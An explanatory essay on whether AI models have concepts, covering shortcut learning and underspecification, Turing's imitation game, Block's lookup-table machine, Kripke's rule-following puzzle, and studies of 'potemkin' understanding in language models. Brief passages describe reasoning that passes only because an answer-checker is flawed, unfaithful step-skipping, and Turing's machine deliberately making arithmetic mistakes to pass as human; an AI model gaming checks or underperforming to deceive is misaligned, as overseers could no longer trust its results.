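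McCoy and colleagues think that many different sets of weights do equally well on MNLI, and that small accidents determine which set a model ends up with after training. They contrast this with children, who hear very different sentences as they grow up but reach similar conclusions about grammar. They suggest that models would vary less if they had stronger built-in preferences or if their training data covered more kinds of sentence.

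### Medical scans and other applications

D'Amour and colleagues found the same instability outside sentence inference. They trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

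Such evaluations are called stress tests. A tester can score subgroups separately, such as cows of different breeds, or draw cases from a different source, such as pictures taken on beaches. She can also alter one picture at a time, perhaps by replacing the grass behind a cow with sand, and see whether the answer changes. Geirhos and colleagues add that a good test on shifted data needs a clear right answer. Pictures of random noise are unlike the training pictures, but they don't meet this requirement because they contain nothing to recognise.

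The medical results are more worrying, because D'Amour and colleagues used models designed for real clinics. Ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the small sample did not seem to explain the larger variation. The evidence from ten copies of a skin-disease classifier is weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain the extra variation for most of those skin types.

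They also repeated the HANS experiment with one hundred copies of a larger BERT. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07, where 1 means the copies ranked in the same order on both tests and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. Choosing the copy with the best MNLI score would have been practically useless for finding one that did well on HANS.

Neural networks are not the only models with this problem. In a simple model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days for which they are infectious. At first, when almost everyone can still catch it, infections grow exponentially at the rate

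β − 1/D

so early case counts reveal only this difference. It is 0.2 per day if β is 0.4 and D is 5, but also if β is 0.25 and D is 20. The two versions fit the first weeks equally well. At the peak, however, about 15% of the population is infected at once if D is 5, and about 48% if D is 20. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by computer, the forecast depended on the initial guess for D.

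Some shortcuts don't come from underspecification. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and their judgment may rest on information that a photograph doesn't contain. A network that relies on the ink can then score higher on held-out photographs than one that relies only on the skin. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural problem, and they would expect every copy of the network to fail in similar ways. The first hundred BERTs had both kinds of problem, since their scores varied widely on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, but all of them failed on misleading passives, perhaps because they shared a bias.

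### Shortcuts in newer language models

Large language models do much better on HANS than BERT did. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o got 82% right without any special training, while the paper's own version of BERT, trained on MNLI, got 52%. A model that always relied on word overlap would get about 50%, so that strategy can't explain GPT-4o's score.

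But a higher score on a stress test doesn't always show a better grasp of the sentences. When Min and colleagues added a formal outline of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score on HANS rose to 87%, but its score on MNLI fell from 91% to 75%. They found that the outlines exaggerated small differences in wording and made the model more likely to reject an entailment. That helps on HANS, where the two sentences in each difficult pair look alike and the right answer is "no".

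Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models by deleting every noun from the sentence pairs. People find many of the resulting pairs difficult or impossible to judge. To compare models, they calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each one kept:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (original score − chance)

For example, RoBERTa, an older model similar to BERT, scored 87.8% on intact MNLI pairs, where chance is 33.3%. Its R of 72 means it still got about 73% right without any nouns.

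The seven large models that answered without writing out their reasoning kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a collection written to fool strong models. Size made little difference. Of two models trained on the same data, the one with 7 billion weights kept 68% on MNLI and the one with 32 billion kept 70%.

The models might have memorised MNLI, which has been online for years. To rule that out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis assembled 368 new pairs from recent Wikipedia text. Other language models wrote most of the second sentences, and volunteers checked the answers. With the nouns deleted, all eight models did better on pairs in MNLI's style than on pairs that avoided its typical cues, such as negation in contradictions. When the researchers instead deleted the small grammatical words that carry these cues, the advantage reversed. This is good evidence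 that the models can use the cues, but weaker evidence that they rely on them when the nouns are present, since even a careful reader will guess from whatever words are left.

The remaining model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers. It kept similar shares on MNLI (43%) and ANLI (38%). The researchers advise caution because this result comes from one model and 400 pairs per task.

Reasoning also creates new opportunities for shortcuts. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines reasoning as a shortcut if the model's answer passes while the prompt contains a hint or the answer-checking program has a flaw, but fails once the researcher removes the hint or fixes the flaw. The written steps may look plausible throughout.

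In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models learned to calculate (a − b) × c with numbers that wrap around at 38, as hours do at 12. They were supposed to work out a − b first, but they skipped this step more often for a few values of c where the problem itself gives a strong clue to the result. If c is 0, skipping it is sensible because the result is always 0. But if c is 19, the result is 0 or 19 depending on a − b, so a model that always answers 0 will often be wrong.

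### People take shortcuts too

People take shortcuts too. Any sensible pupil would skip the subtraction when c is 0, but other shortcuts are less justified. Geirhos and colleagues describe a student who memorises a chapter and gets a better mark than a classmate who tried to understand it. People also recognise objects faster in places where they expect to see them. On a sample of HANS, crowd workers averaged 76%, below GPT-4o's score on the test, while three linguists averaged 97%. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people wrongly conclude that Jerry played the violin.

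So using a shortcut doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a concept, unless we would say the same about people who use one. But the crowd workers' errors followed a different pattern from BERT's. The workers were right 75% of the time when the answer was "entailment" and 77% when it wasn't, so word overlap can't explain most of their mistakes. Removing an object's usual background also impairs people's recognition of it much less than a network's.

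The same distinction matters for animals. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for the smell. People also use smell to identify things, but that doesn't mean the rats had good colour vision.

### What more examples can rule out

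McCoy and colleagues also tried to remove the overlap shortcut by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data. BERT then did very well on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. To check whether it had only learned the templates, they retrained it with some held back. It handled unfamiliar sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably", but got 0% on passives where the entailment held, which copies of BERT trained on MNLI alone get almost entirely right. The added data still contained many passives where the entailment didn't hold, so BERT had probably learned another shortcut, answering "no" to passives in general.

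In the cow example, adding a labelled picture of a cow on a beach rules out "animal on grass" and "cow on grass". Adding a sheep in a pasture rules out "cow, or any animal on grass", which leaves only "cow". Only one rule is left because we described the pictures with just three questions. Real pictures also differ in light, distance, breed and many other ways, and every kind of picture we omit leaves more rules possible. A test case counts only against rules that give the wrong answer for it. A network that misses most cows on beaches isn't sorting by "cow" alone, but one that finds them all may still miss cows in barns. Some philosophers argue that no finite list of cases could show which rule a network is following.

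Testers also have to think of cases where a shortcut would fail. Geirhos and colleagues mention the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of common-sense questions about language that its designers meant to rule out shortcuts. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers found shortcuts the designers had not foreseen.

A good result on even a well-chosen stress test applies only to the particular trained copy tested. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing copies trained with several random seeds before drawing conclusions about a type of model. A developer who retrains her network, even on the same pictures, has to repeat the test with the cow on the beach.

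## Could a system give every right answer and still lack the concept?

Every finite test leaves out some cases, so a system can pass it by using a shortcut. But suppose a system could correctly answer every possible question about haiku, including questions about one-line haiku and poems that nobody has written yet. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system could still lack the concept, and much of their dispute goes back to a paper meant to avoid such questions.

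### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because settling it by the ordinary meaning of the words would take something like an opinion poll, which he considers absurd. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that within about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

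Turing draws no conclusion from a machine's failure at the game, because a machine might think very differently from a person. Success also depends more on giving humanlike answers than on giving right ones. In his sample dialogue, someone asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and after thirty seconds gets the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. He doesn't comment on that error, but he says later that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

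The part of the paper that bears most directly on concepts is an imaginary oral exam about a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The candidate agrees that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing says examiners use such questions to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". He doubts that anyone would dismiss a machine that could keep this up as "an easy contrivance", a phrase he takes to cover tricks such as playing a recording of a sonnet at the right moment.

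### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described what is in effect a recording long enough to pass the oral exam. He wanted to refute the idea that intelligence consists in behaving intelligently, so he first stated it as strongly as he could.

Block thought human judges were a weak point in Turing's game. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines, had fooled people in short conversations by picking out key words such as "father" to imitate a psychiatrist. Block's improved definition therefore removes the judge and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. Because the definition requires only a capacity, it includes people who are paralysed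 or who choose to act stupid.

Block's machine picks its replies from a stored list of conversations. A person can type only a limited number of sentences in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. A large, clever and well-funded team could in principle list every one in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what a particular person would say. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way for the hour.

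The list contains a sensible reply to whatever the interrogator types, so the machine satisfies the definition. It could pass the exam on the sonnet, because the list includes the remark about Christmas and a good answer to it. Yet Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

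Block accepts that a programmed machine could be intelligent. Its programmers could build in general methods of learning and solving problems, and the machine would then be using its own intelligence. He doesn't require it to work as people do. If we met Martians who wrote good journal articles and enjoyed our films, he argues, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked differently. Block rules out one sort of process without saying which sorts would count as intelligent, and he admits that he can't say much about the "richness" his imagined machine lacks.

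For haiku, for example, Valiant's definition treats a table of verdicts on every possible short poem as equivalent to a program that counts syllables and looks for a season. If someone changes the program's required count from seventeen to eighteen, its verdict changes on a vast number of poems at once. The table has nothing that corresponds to this count, and changing one of its verdicts leaves all the others as they were.

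### The size of the table

Such a machine could not physically exist, at least in any ordinary way. Block takes an estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words, and assumes for argument's sake that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>

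which is far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block replies that this doesn't matter because the definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. He also suggests ways to shrink the list, such as restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or storing shared openings only once. But he concedes that the list would still become too large as conversations got longer.

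The size of a lookup table matters more when the question is about an actual machine. Even a table of verdicts on twelve-word poems in Basic English, which has 850 words, would need 850<sup>12</sup> rows, or about 10<sup>35</sup>. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, far fewer than one per row. If it judged all those poems correctly, it would have to use regularities that many poems share.

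The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block replies that Dennett has then accepted psychologism, because the condition on search concerns the process inside the machine. He also finds the condition ambiguous. It may exclude people if it requires a system to avoid exponential growth altogether, and it may admit some reduced version of Block's own machine if a system only has to postpone the growth for long enough.

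Block also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body and so replies exactly as she would, without a huge table. He thinks it would be computing trajectories and not doing philosophy, though he admits his case for this is incomplete. I find this example much less convincing than the table. The simulation would include a counterpart of everything that happens in her brain while she thinks, so it is harder to say what it lacks.

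Dennett's clause excludes the full table, but a system can compress its examples and still use the wrong rule. The rule "animal on grass" is also much shorter than a list of pictures. And a real network doesn't have to get every possible poem right to score well. If a test contains 2,000 published haiku, a large network could have memorised many of them.

### Plus and quus

Block's machine gives sensible answers by the wrong method. Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein raises a different doubt, about whether anything determines which rule a person is following. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, summarises the problem. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone now asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic asks how you know that by "+" you didn't always mean another function, "quus", for which the right answer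 is 5. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes this function with the symbol ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise

There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56, and addition and quus give the same answer to every one. A model that gets them all right could therefore be computing either function. The two functions give different answers to 68 + 57, but another function might match addition up to 68 and differ from it at 69. However many sums a tester includes, some function other than addition will give the same answers to all of them.

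So far this resembles underspecification, where several rules fit a network's training data. But Kripke's sceptic grants you every fact about your past behaviour and your mind, and asks which of them makes it true that you meant addition, not how an observer could find out. You could reply that your method was to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic then asks how you know that by "count" you didn't mean "quount", which matches counting for small heaps and gives 5 for larger ones. The same question arises about every word in any rule you state.

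### Simplicity, dispositions and structure

Addition is a simpler rule than quus, which needs an extra clause about 57. This probably helps explain why children learn to add rather than "quadd", and why the usual ways of training networks would favour addition too. But it doesn't answer the sceptic. Kripke points out that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what someone means only if there is already a fact about what they mean. Someone could also have learned the more complicated rule.

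A more promising answer is that you meant addition because you were disposed to say "125" if asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three standard difficulties with this answer: finitude, systematic errors and the normative character of meaning. People's dispositions cover only finitely many sums, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. People also make systematic mistakes. If a pupil always forgets to carry, her dispositions fit some other function perfectly, yet we say she is adding badly, not that she is computing the other function well. Finally, what you meant is supposed to determine what you should answer, and a disposition determines only what you would answer.

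The usual repair is to consider what you would say if you had unlimited memory and never got tired or confused. People who object that Block's machine handles only conversations of limited length make the same suggestion. Block agrees that people could in some sense go on for ever. But he says that to describe that idealised person, we have to separate the mechanisms that process language from memory, motivation and whatever else interferes, and then we are no longer talking only about behaviour.

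That leaves the structure inside the person or machine. If an engineer opens a calculator and finds circuits that add digits column by column and carry, with no component that checks whether a number has reached 57, she has good reason to rule out quus. But real calculators have limits. In a common 32-bit format for whole numbers, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648. Strictly, the circuit computes a function that differs from addition beyond a certain size, much as quus does. We call it an adder that overflows because we know what its designers wanted. Kripke makes a similar point about machines that break down. We can predict a machine's outputs from its structure, but we need an outside purpose or standard to say which of them are errors.

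On Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke proposes describing when people are entitled to say that someone means addition, instead of looking for a fact that makes it true. A teacher may say it of a child once the child's answers agree with the community's often enough and any mistakes aren't bizarre. This is very close to scoring outputs. Many philosophers reject the proposal, but the puzzle behind it applies equally to people, so the puzzle is no special reason to deny that machines have concepts.

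A tester can examine the calculator's structure to find out whether it uses one procedure for all the sums or stores separate answers for particular ones, though she can't find a component that guarantees addition for every number.

### Two styles of computation

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, makes this difference more precise by calling a step in a computation "content-specific" if it leads to correct results only because of the particular things its input and output represent. An image classifier goes from some pixel patterns to the label "train", and from others to "cherry". Both steps are usually right, but we can't work out which pixels should lead to "cherry" from knowing which should lead to "train".

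Other inference steps work the same way whatever their subject. From "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow", a reasoner can conclude that Abe flies, and the same inference works if we replace sparrows with robins. Someone might instead go directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" out of habit, without using the premise that dogs bark, and that habit wouldn't help them reason about parrots.

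Shea describes a basic trained network as largely a collection of content-specific input-output dispositions. He compares this to a look-up table, which needs a line for every possible input, but adds that the network as a whole doesn't work like one, because later layers can reuse what an earlier layer has computed. He also describes networks that keep a separate store of past cases and compare a new case with each stored one by the same procedure, whatever the cases contain. So storing examples doesn't by itself show that a system lacks a concept, since much depends on what the system can do with them.

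The level of description also matters. A network does the same multiplication and addition on every input, but Shea is concerned with the patterns of activity that represent things such as trains. Similarly, Block's machine searches its list in the same way whatever the interrogator types, but its reply is sensible only because a programmer put that reply after that remark.

Shea thinks human concepts take part in both styles and connect them, and he doesn't treat content-specific steps as a defect. The step from seeing a cat to thinking "that's a cat" is probably trained and content-specific, but the thought can then be used in any argument about cats. A haiku sorter could recognize haiku without being able to reason about them. Whether a given network can do both is an empirical question. Shea cites evidence that some components of transformers, the design behind most language models, do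 fairly general jobs, such as tracking which expressions refer to the same thing.

### Systematic understanding

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defines understanding in a way that could apply to both people and machines. Under this definition, a system understands a property of a target, such as the shape of a planet's orbit, if it meets four conditions. First, the system contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target. Second, the model tracks the property without memorising it. Third, stable links connect the parts of the model to parts of the target. For a network, these links include the steps that turn the world into input and output into predictions. Fourth, the system itself can use the model to derive approximate facts about the property.

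Understanding of this kind comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded planetary positions carefully and could predict nearby ones, but he had little grasp of the pattern. Johannes Kepler understood more because he could derive the positions from ellipses. A look-up table ranks lowest because it needs a new entry for every case it covers.

Freeborn measures this by description length. If H is a rule and D is the data, the rule compresses the data when

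L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L is a length in bits and L(D | H) is what remains to be written once we have the rule. Suppose an anthology has 2,000 poems, half of them haiku. Listing the verdicts takes 2,000 bits. Suppose a rule about syllables and seasons takes 300 bits and misjudges twenty poems. Naming each exception takes 11 bits, because 2<sup>11</sup> is 2,048, so the total is 300 + 220 = 520 bits. That is a large saving. But if the anthology prints only its haiku on three lines, a 50-bit rule about counting lines does much better, with no exceptions at all.

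Freeborn recognises this problem, so he requires the compression to capture regularities that hold across the target, not just in one sample. He checks this with a kind of stress test that varies only features that shouldn't matter, such as a poem's layout. He acknowledges that deciding which features shouldn't matter requires some prior view of the concept.

Block's table would pass this check, because it has a correct entry for every variation. Freeborn treats stability as necessary but not sufficient, and expects that a stable system will usually have compressed something. That is reasonable for machines we could build. The full table is the exception, and it fails his definition only because of how it is organised internally.

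He argues that actual networks often do understand in this sense, but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of fragments that each work locally instead of a few principles that work everywhere. He leaves language models for separate treatment, because understanding language is different from understanding the world it describes. He also says he isn't analysing the everyday notion of understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness, for example, could accept his whole account and still say that no network understands anything.

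### Definition and evidence

The claim that understanding consists in giving the right outputs is easy to confuse with the claim that right outputs are evidence of understanding. In later work, Block attributes the first claim to Turing, calling his proposal an especially influential behaviourist definition of intelligence. Turing's own wording is looser, since he replaces the question of whether machines can think and doesn't analyse the word "think".

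Block's machine is a strong objection to the first claim but a much weaker one to the second, which Block accepts. He says we normally judge intelligence by what a system can do, but that this can mislead us. In his example, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. It was reasonable to be impressed by his moves, but they stop being evidence of his skill once we know how he chose them. Turing notes that we can't feel other people's thoughts either, and usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

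Probability theory gives a way to measure such evidence. The odds that a system has a concept, after it passes a test, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(pass | has the concept) / P(pass | lacks the concept)

Suppose a sorter with the haiku concept has a 95% chance of passing a test on the anthology, and one that only counts lines has the same chance. If counting lines is the only alternative we take seriously, the ratio of the two chances is 1, and a pass is no evidence that the sorter has the concept. On a test with many one-line haiku, the chances might be 90% and 1%, a ratio of 90. If we think that half the sorters without the concept count lines and the other half use some other trick that passes half the time, the chance of passing without the concept rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50%, or 25.5%, and the ratio drops to about 3.5.

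Nobody could build Block's full table, so it has almost no effect on this calculation. A partial table of well-known haiku could affect it a lot, especially if the tester took her questions from the same books the haiku came from.

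## Why can an exam that works for people fail for models?

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a short exam can tell us a lot about a person because people usually misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways, but that it may not tell us as much about a language model. For example, a teacher who has marked haiku for years knows the mistakes her pupils usually make. Some put eight syllables in the middle line, some accept any three lines with seventeen syllables in total, and some think a haiku has to be about nature. She can catch all three mistakes with a couple of well-chosen poems. She doesn't test for the countless other possible misreadings of the rules because her pupils never make them.

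### Keystones and potemkins

Like Valiant, they treat a concept as a function. X is the set of all strings of text that are relevant to the concept, including possible examples of it and possible definitions. An interpretation of the concept is any function

f: X → {0, 1}

that returns 1 for the strings it counts as valid and 0 for the rest. One interpretation, f<sup>∗</sup>, is correct. The set F<sub>h</sub> contains the ways in which people interpret the concept, so every member of it except f<sup>∗</sup> is a human misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues take F<sub>h</sub> to be small because people's mistakes follow a pattern. Someone who believes in an eight-syllable middle line will write one haiku after another with the same fault.

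A keystone is a minimal set S of strings from X that meets this condition:

if f is in F<sub>h</sub> and f(x) = f<sup>∗</sup>(x) for every x in S, then f = f<sup>∗</sup>

In other words, nobody who misunderstands the concept gets every string in S right. "Minimal" means that S would no longer meet the condition if the examiner removed any string.

In the table below, each column is a three-line poem and each row is an interpretation. The correct interpretation is the rule taught in school, three lines with five, seven and five syllables. The other rows are misreadings.

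| Reading of "haiku" | Rain, 5-7-5 | Snow, 6-6-5 | Tax form, 5-7-5 | Train, 4-7-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 5-7-5 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Human: 5-8-5 | No | No | No | No |
| Human: any seventeen syllables on three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human: 5-7-5, but only about nature | Yes | No | No | No |
| Non-human: 5-7-5, or anything about a train | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The snow poem and the tax poem together form a keystone, because each of the three human misreadings gets at least one of them wrong. The examiner needs both, since a pupil who accepts any seventeen syllables would pass on the tax poem alone, and the other two kinds of pupil would pass on the snow poem alone. But a model that accepts anything about a train gets both poems right. It gets only the train poem wrong, and a teacher has no reason to include that poem because all her pupils would get it right.

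Mancoridis and colleagues write F<sub>l</sub> for the set of all ways a language model could interpret the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation f agrees with f<sup>∗</sup> on every string in a keystone but differs from f<sup>∗</sup> on some other string. Any string that such a model gets wrong, such as the train poem in the table, is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

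The paper's main result is that keystones are a valid test for models if F<sub>l</sub> = F<sub>h</sub>. This follows from the definition, because any model that passed would then have one of the human interpretations, and the only human interpretation that passes is the correct one. The condition is stricter than necessary. The exam would still be valid if models misread concepts in ways humans don't, as long as every such misreading led to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. For example, a model that accepted anything about snow would fail the exam in the table.

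The teacher could add the train poem to her exam, but a model might have a similar rule about bicycles. If F<sub>l</sub> contained every possible function on X, the only keystone would be X itself, for the same reason that no finite list of sums can rule out every alternative to addition. Real models are less arbitrary because training favours some functions over others, but no one knows their typical misreadings as well as a teacher knows her pupils'.

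### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for one kind of potemkin, a concept that a model can define but not use. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to fill in the missing last word of the third line of a four-line poem. The first line ended in "out", but GPT-4o supplied "soft", which sounds more like "frost" and "lost", the last words of the second and fourth lines. In reply to a further question, it recognised that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme.

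In the main experiment, the keystone for each concept was a single question asking for its definition. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025, included GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and the reasoning model R1. If a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers counted how often it made mistakes in three tasks that required using the concept.

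In one task, models classified ten examples of each literary or game-theory concept, five genuine and five false. The literary examples were either new or came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples. For the biases, the models read forty posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and judged whether each writer showed a given bias, such as assuming the worst possible outcome.

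In another task, models had to produce an example that met extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity", or a table of payoffs in which one player had a strategy that was always better than their other strategies. The remaining task was editing. Besides repairing poems, models had to change games so that they gained or lost some property, and add a line to a Reddit post that would introduce or remove a bias.

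The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, which is 211 of the 224 definitions. After a correct definition, the potemkin rate was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. These figures are not directly comparable. A model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so for classification the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers:

rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

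A rate of 1 then means the model did no better than guessing. The rate of 0.55 means about 27% of the verdicts were wrong. A model would get this rate, for example, if it knew the answer to 45% of the questions, guessed on the other 55%, and got half of its guesses right. The rates for generation and editing needed no such correction, so the models actually failed 40% of the time in those tasks.

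The doubling has caused confusion. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, criticizes it for making the numbers look bigger. That is a reasonable criticism of the headline figure, but the post then halves all three rates, although only one had been doubled. The conference version of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues adds to the confusion by giving an overall classification rate of 0.44, although the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.

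Averaging the seven models' results for each subject, and undoing the doubling, gives the following percentages of wrong answers.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising examples from game theory and worst at producing them. Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory generation task that counted. The extra conditions in the prompts probably explain part of this. One prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of "Pareto-optimal" outcomes (those where no player can do better without another doing worse), and could also require every number in the table to be different. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily get that wrong. The graders also checked whether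 examples met the conditions, so a model could apparently fail with a good analogy that lacked the required word "gravity".

The overall editing rate also mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits. For the biases, the answer key may be part of the difficulty. Three psychologists labelled each post, and the researchers treated the majority's label as correct, so whenever the psychologists split two to one, one of the experts would have been marked wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong about 9% of the game-theory examples but 41% of the posts, and that gap is hard to attribute to a general inability to use what it can define.

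Still, extra conditions can't explain the 27% of literary examples that the models misjudged, and the concepts included some as simple as the haiku. For these literary concepts, a correct definition was poor evidence that a model would apply the concept correctly.

Asking a model to define a concept may be too weak a test of whether it understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues note that we might not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until we see her use it a few times, so they simulated longer exams in which a model had to define the concept and also classify several examples correctly. They counted a model that passed as understanding the concept only if it then answered ten further questions correctly. Lengthening the exam improved the results only modestly.

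Ten out of ten is a severe standard, however. If a model gets each question right with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it gets all ten right with a probability of

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35

and with 73% accuracy the probability is only about 4%. So a model could do much better after a longer exam and still usually fail by this standard.

### Does the model agree with itself?

A pupil who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables writes poems to that pattern and accepts other people's poems if they follow it. She is wrong but consistent, and the models might have misunderstood concepts in the same way. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept, 2,880 items in all. They then showed each model its own items in a separate conversation and asked whether each one was an example of the concept.

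The incoherence score is twice the share of cases where the model's verdict contradicted its earlier intention. The average was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64, which is 32% of cases, and Claude 3.5 scored nearly as high. On game theory, Claude contradicted itself slightly more than half the time, which is no better than chance. But o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 0.03, and Gemini scored 0.09.

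Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins arise from conflicting notions of a concept as well as wrong ones. That fits GPT-4o and Claude fairly well but Gemini less well, since Gemini's answers contradicted each other in fewer than 5% of cases but it misclassified about 27% of other people's examples. Gemini may have a wrong but consistent notion of some concepts. Or its own examples may have been typical ones, which are easy to recognise, while the students and poets supplied harder ones.

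The result is also hard to fit into the framework, in which every model has a single interpretation f that gives each string one verdict. A model that writes a poem as a haiku and then denies that it is one has no fixed verdict on the poem. Even an exam that contains every relevant string can mislead us about such a model, because the model may answer the same question differently next time or in another setting.

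People also contradict themselves. A poet who rereads her haiku and notices an eighth syllable in a line has written something she judges not to be a haiku, and we would say she caught a slip. One contradiction therefore shows little about whether someone grasps a concept. GPT-4o's contradiction rate of 32% is too high to dismiss as occasional slips, though people might also do worse than we expect on unfamiliar terms such as "anacoluthon", a sudden break in the grammar of a sentence.

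### The automatic "lower bound"

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test that needs no human graders. It starts with multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. If the model answers one correctly, it writes five new questions about the same concept, answers them, and writes a version of each answer with a subtle mistake. The same model then grades all the answers in separate conversations. It should accept the originals and reject the altered versions, and each time it does otherwise counts as a potemkin.

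In one example, Claude correctly answered that two people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they would be third cousins. This is right, because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both people. But when Claude graded this answer, it rejected it.

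The overall potemkin rate was 0.62, again after doubling, so 31% of the grades were not what they should have been. The rates ranged from 0.36 for Claude to 0.86 for Gemini. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true rate. When a model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood something either in answering, if the answer is wrong, or in grading, if the answer is right, as with the cousins. When it accepts a bad answer, its mistake goes uncounted, so the true rate can only be higher.

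This reasoning doesn't cover the spoiled answers. Suppose a model understands every concept perfectly, but one in five of its spoiled answers is still acceptable because the change it made was too slight. When it grades these answers, it rightly accepts them, and each counts as a potemkin. Since half of all the answers are spoiled ones, 10% of the grades count as wrong, and the reported rate is 0.20 when it should be 0. Failing to spoil an answer could be a sign of misunderstanding, but it could also be a failure to follow an odd instruction.

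Disagreements can have other causes that don't reflect a poor grasp of the concept. The prompt required the model to accept an answer only if its reasoning was "completely correct", so the model might reject a right answer because the explanation was clumsy. It might also miss an arithmetic mistake or a wrong date that has nothing to do with the concept.

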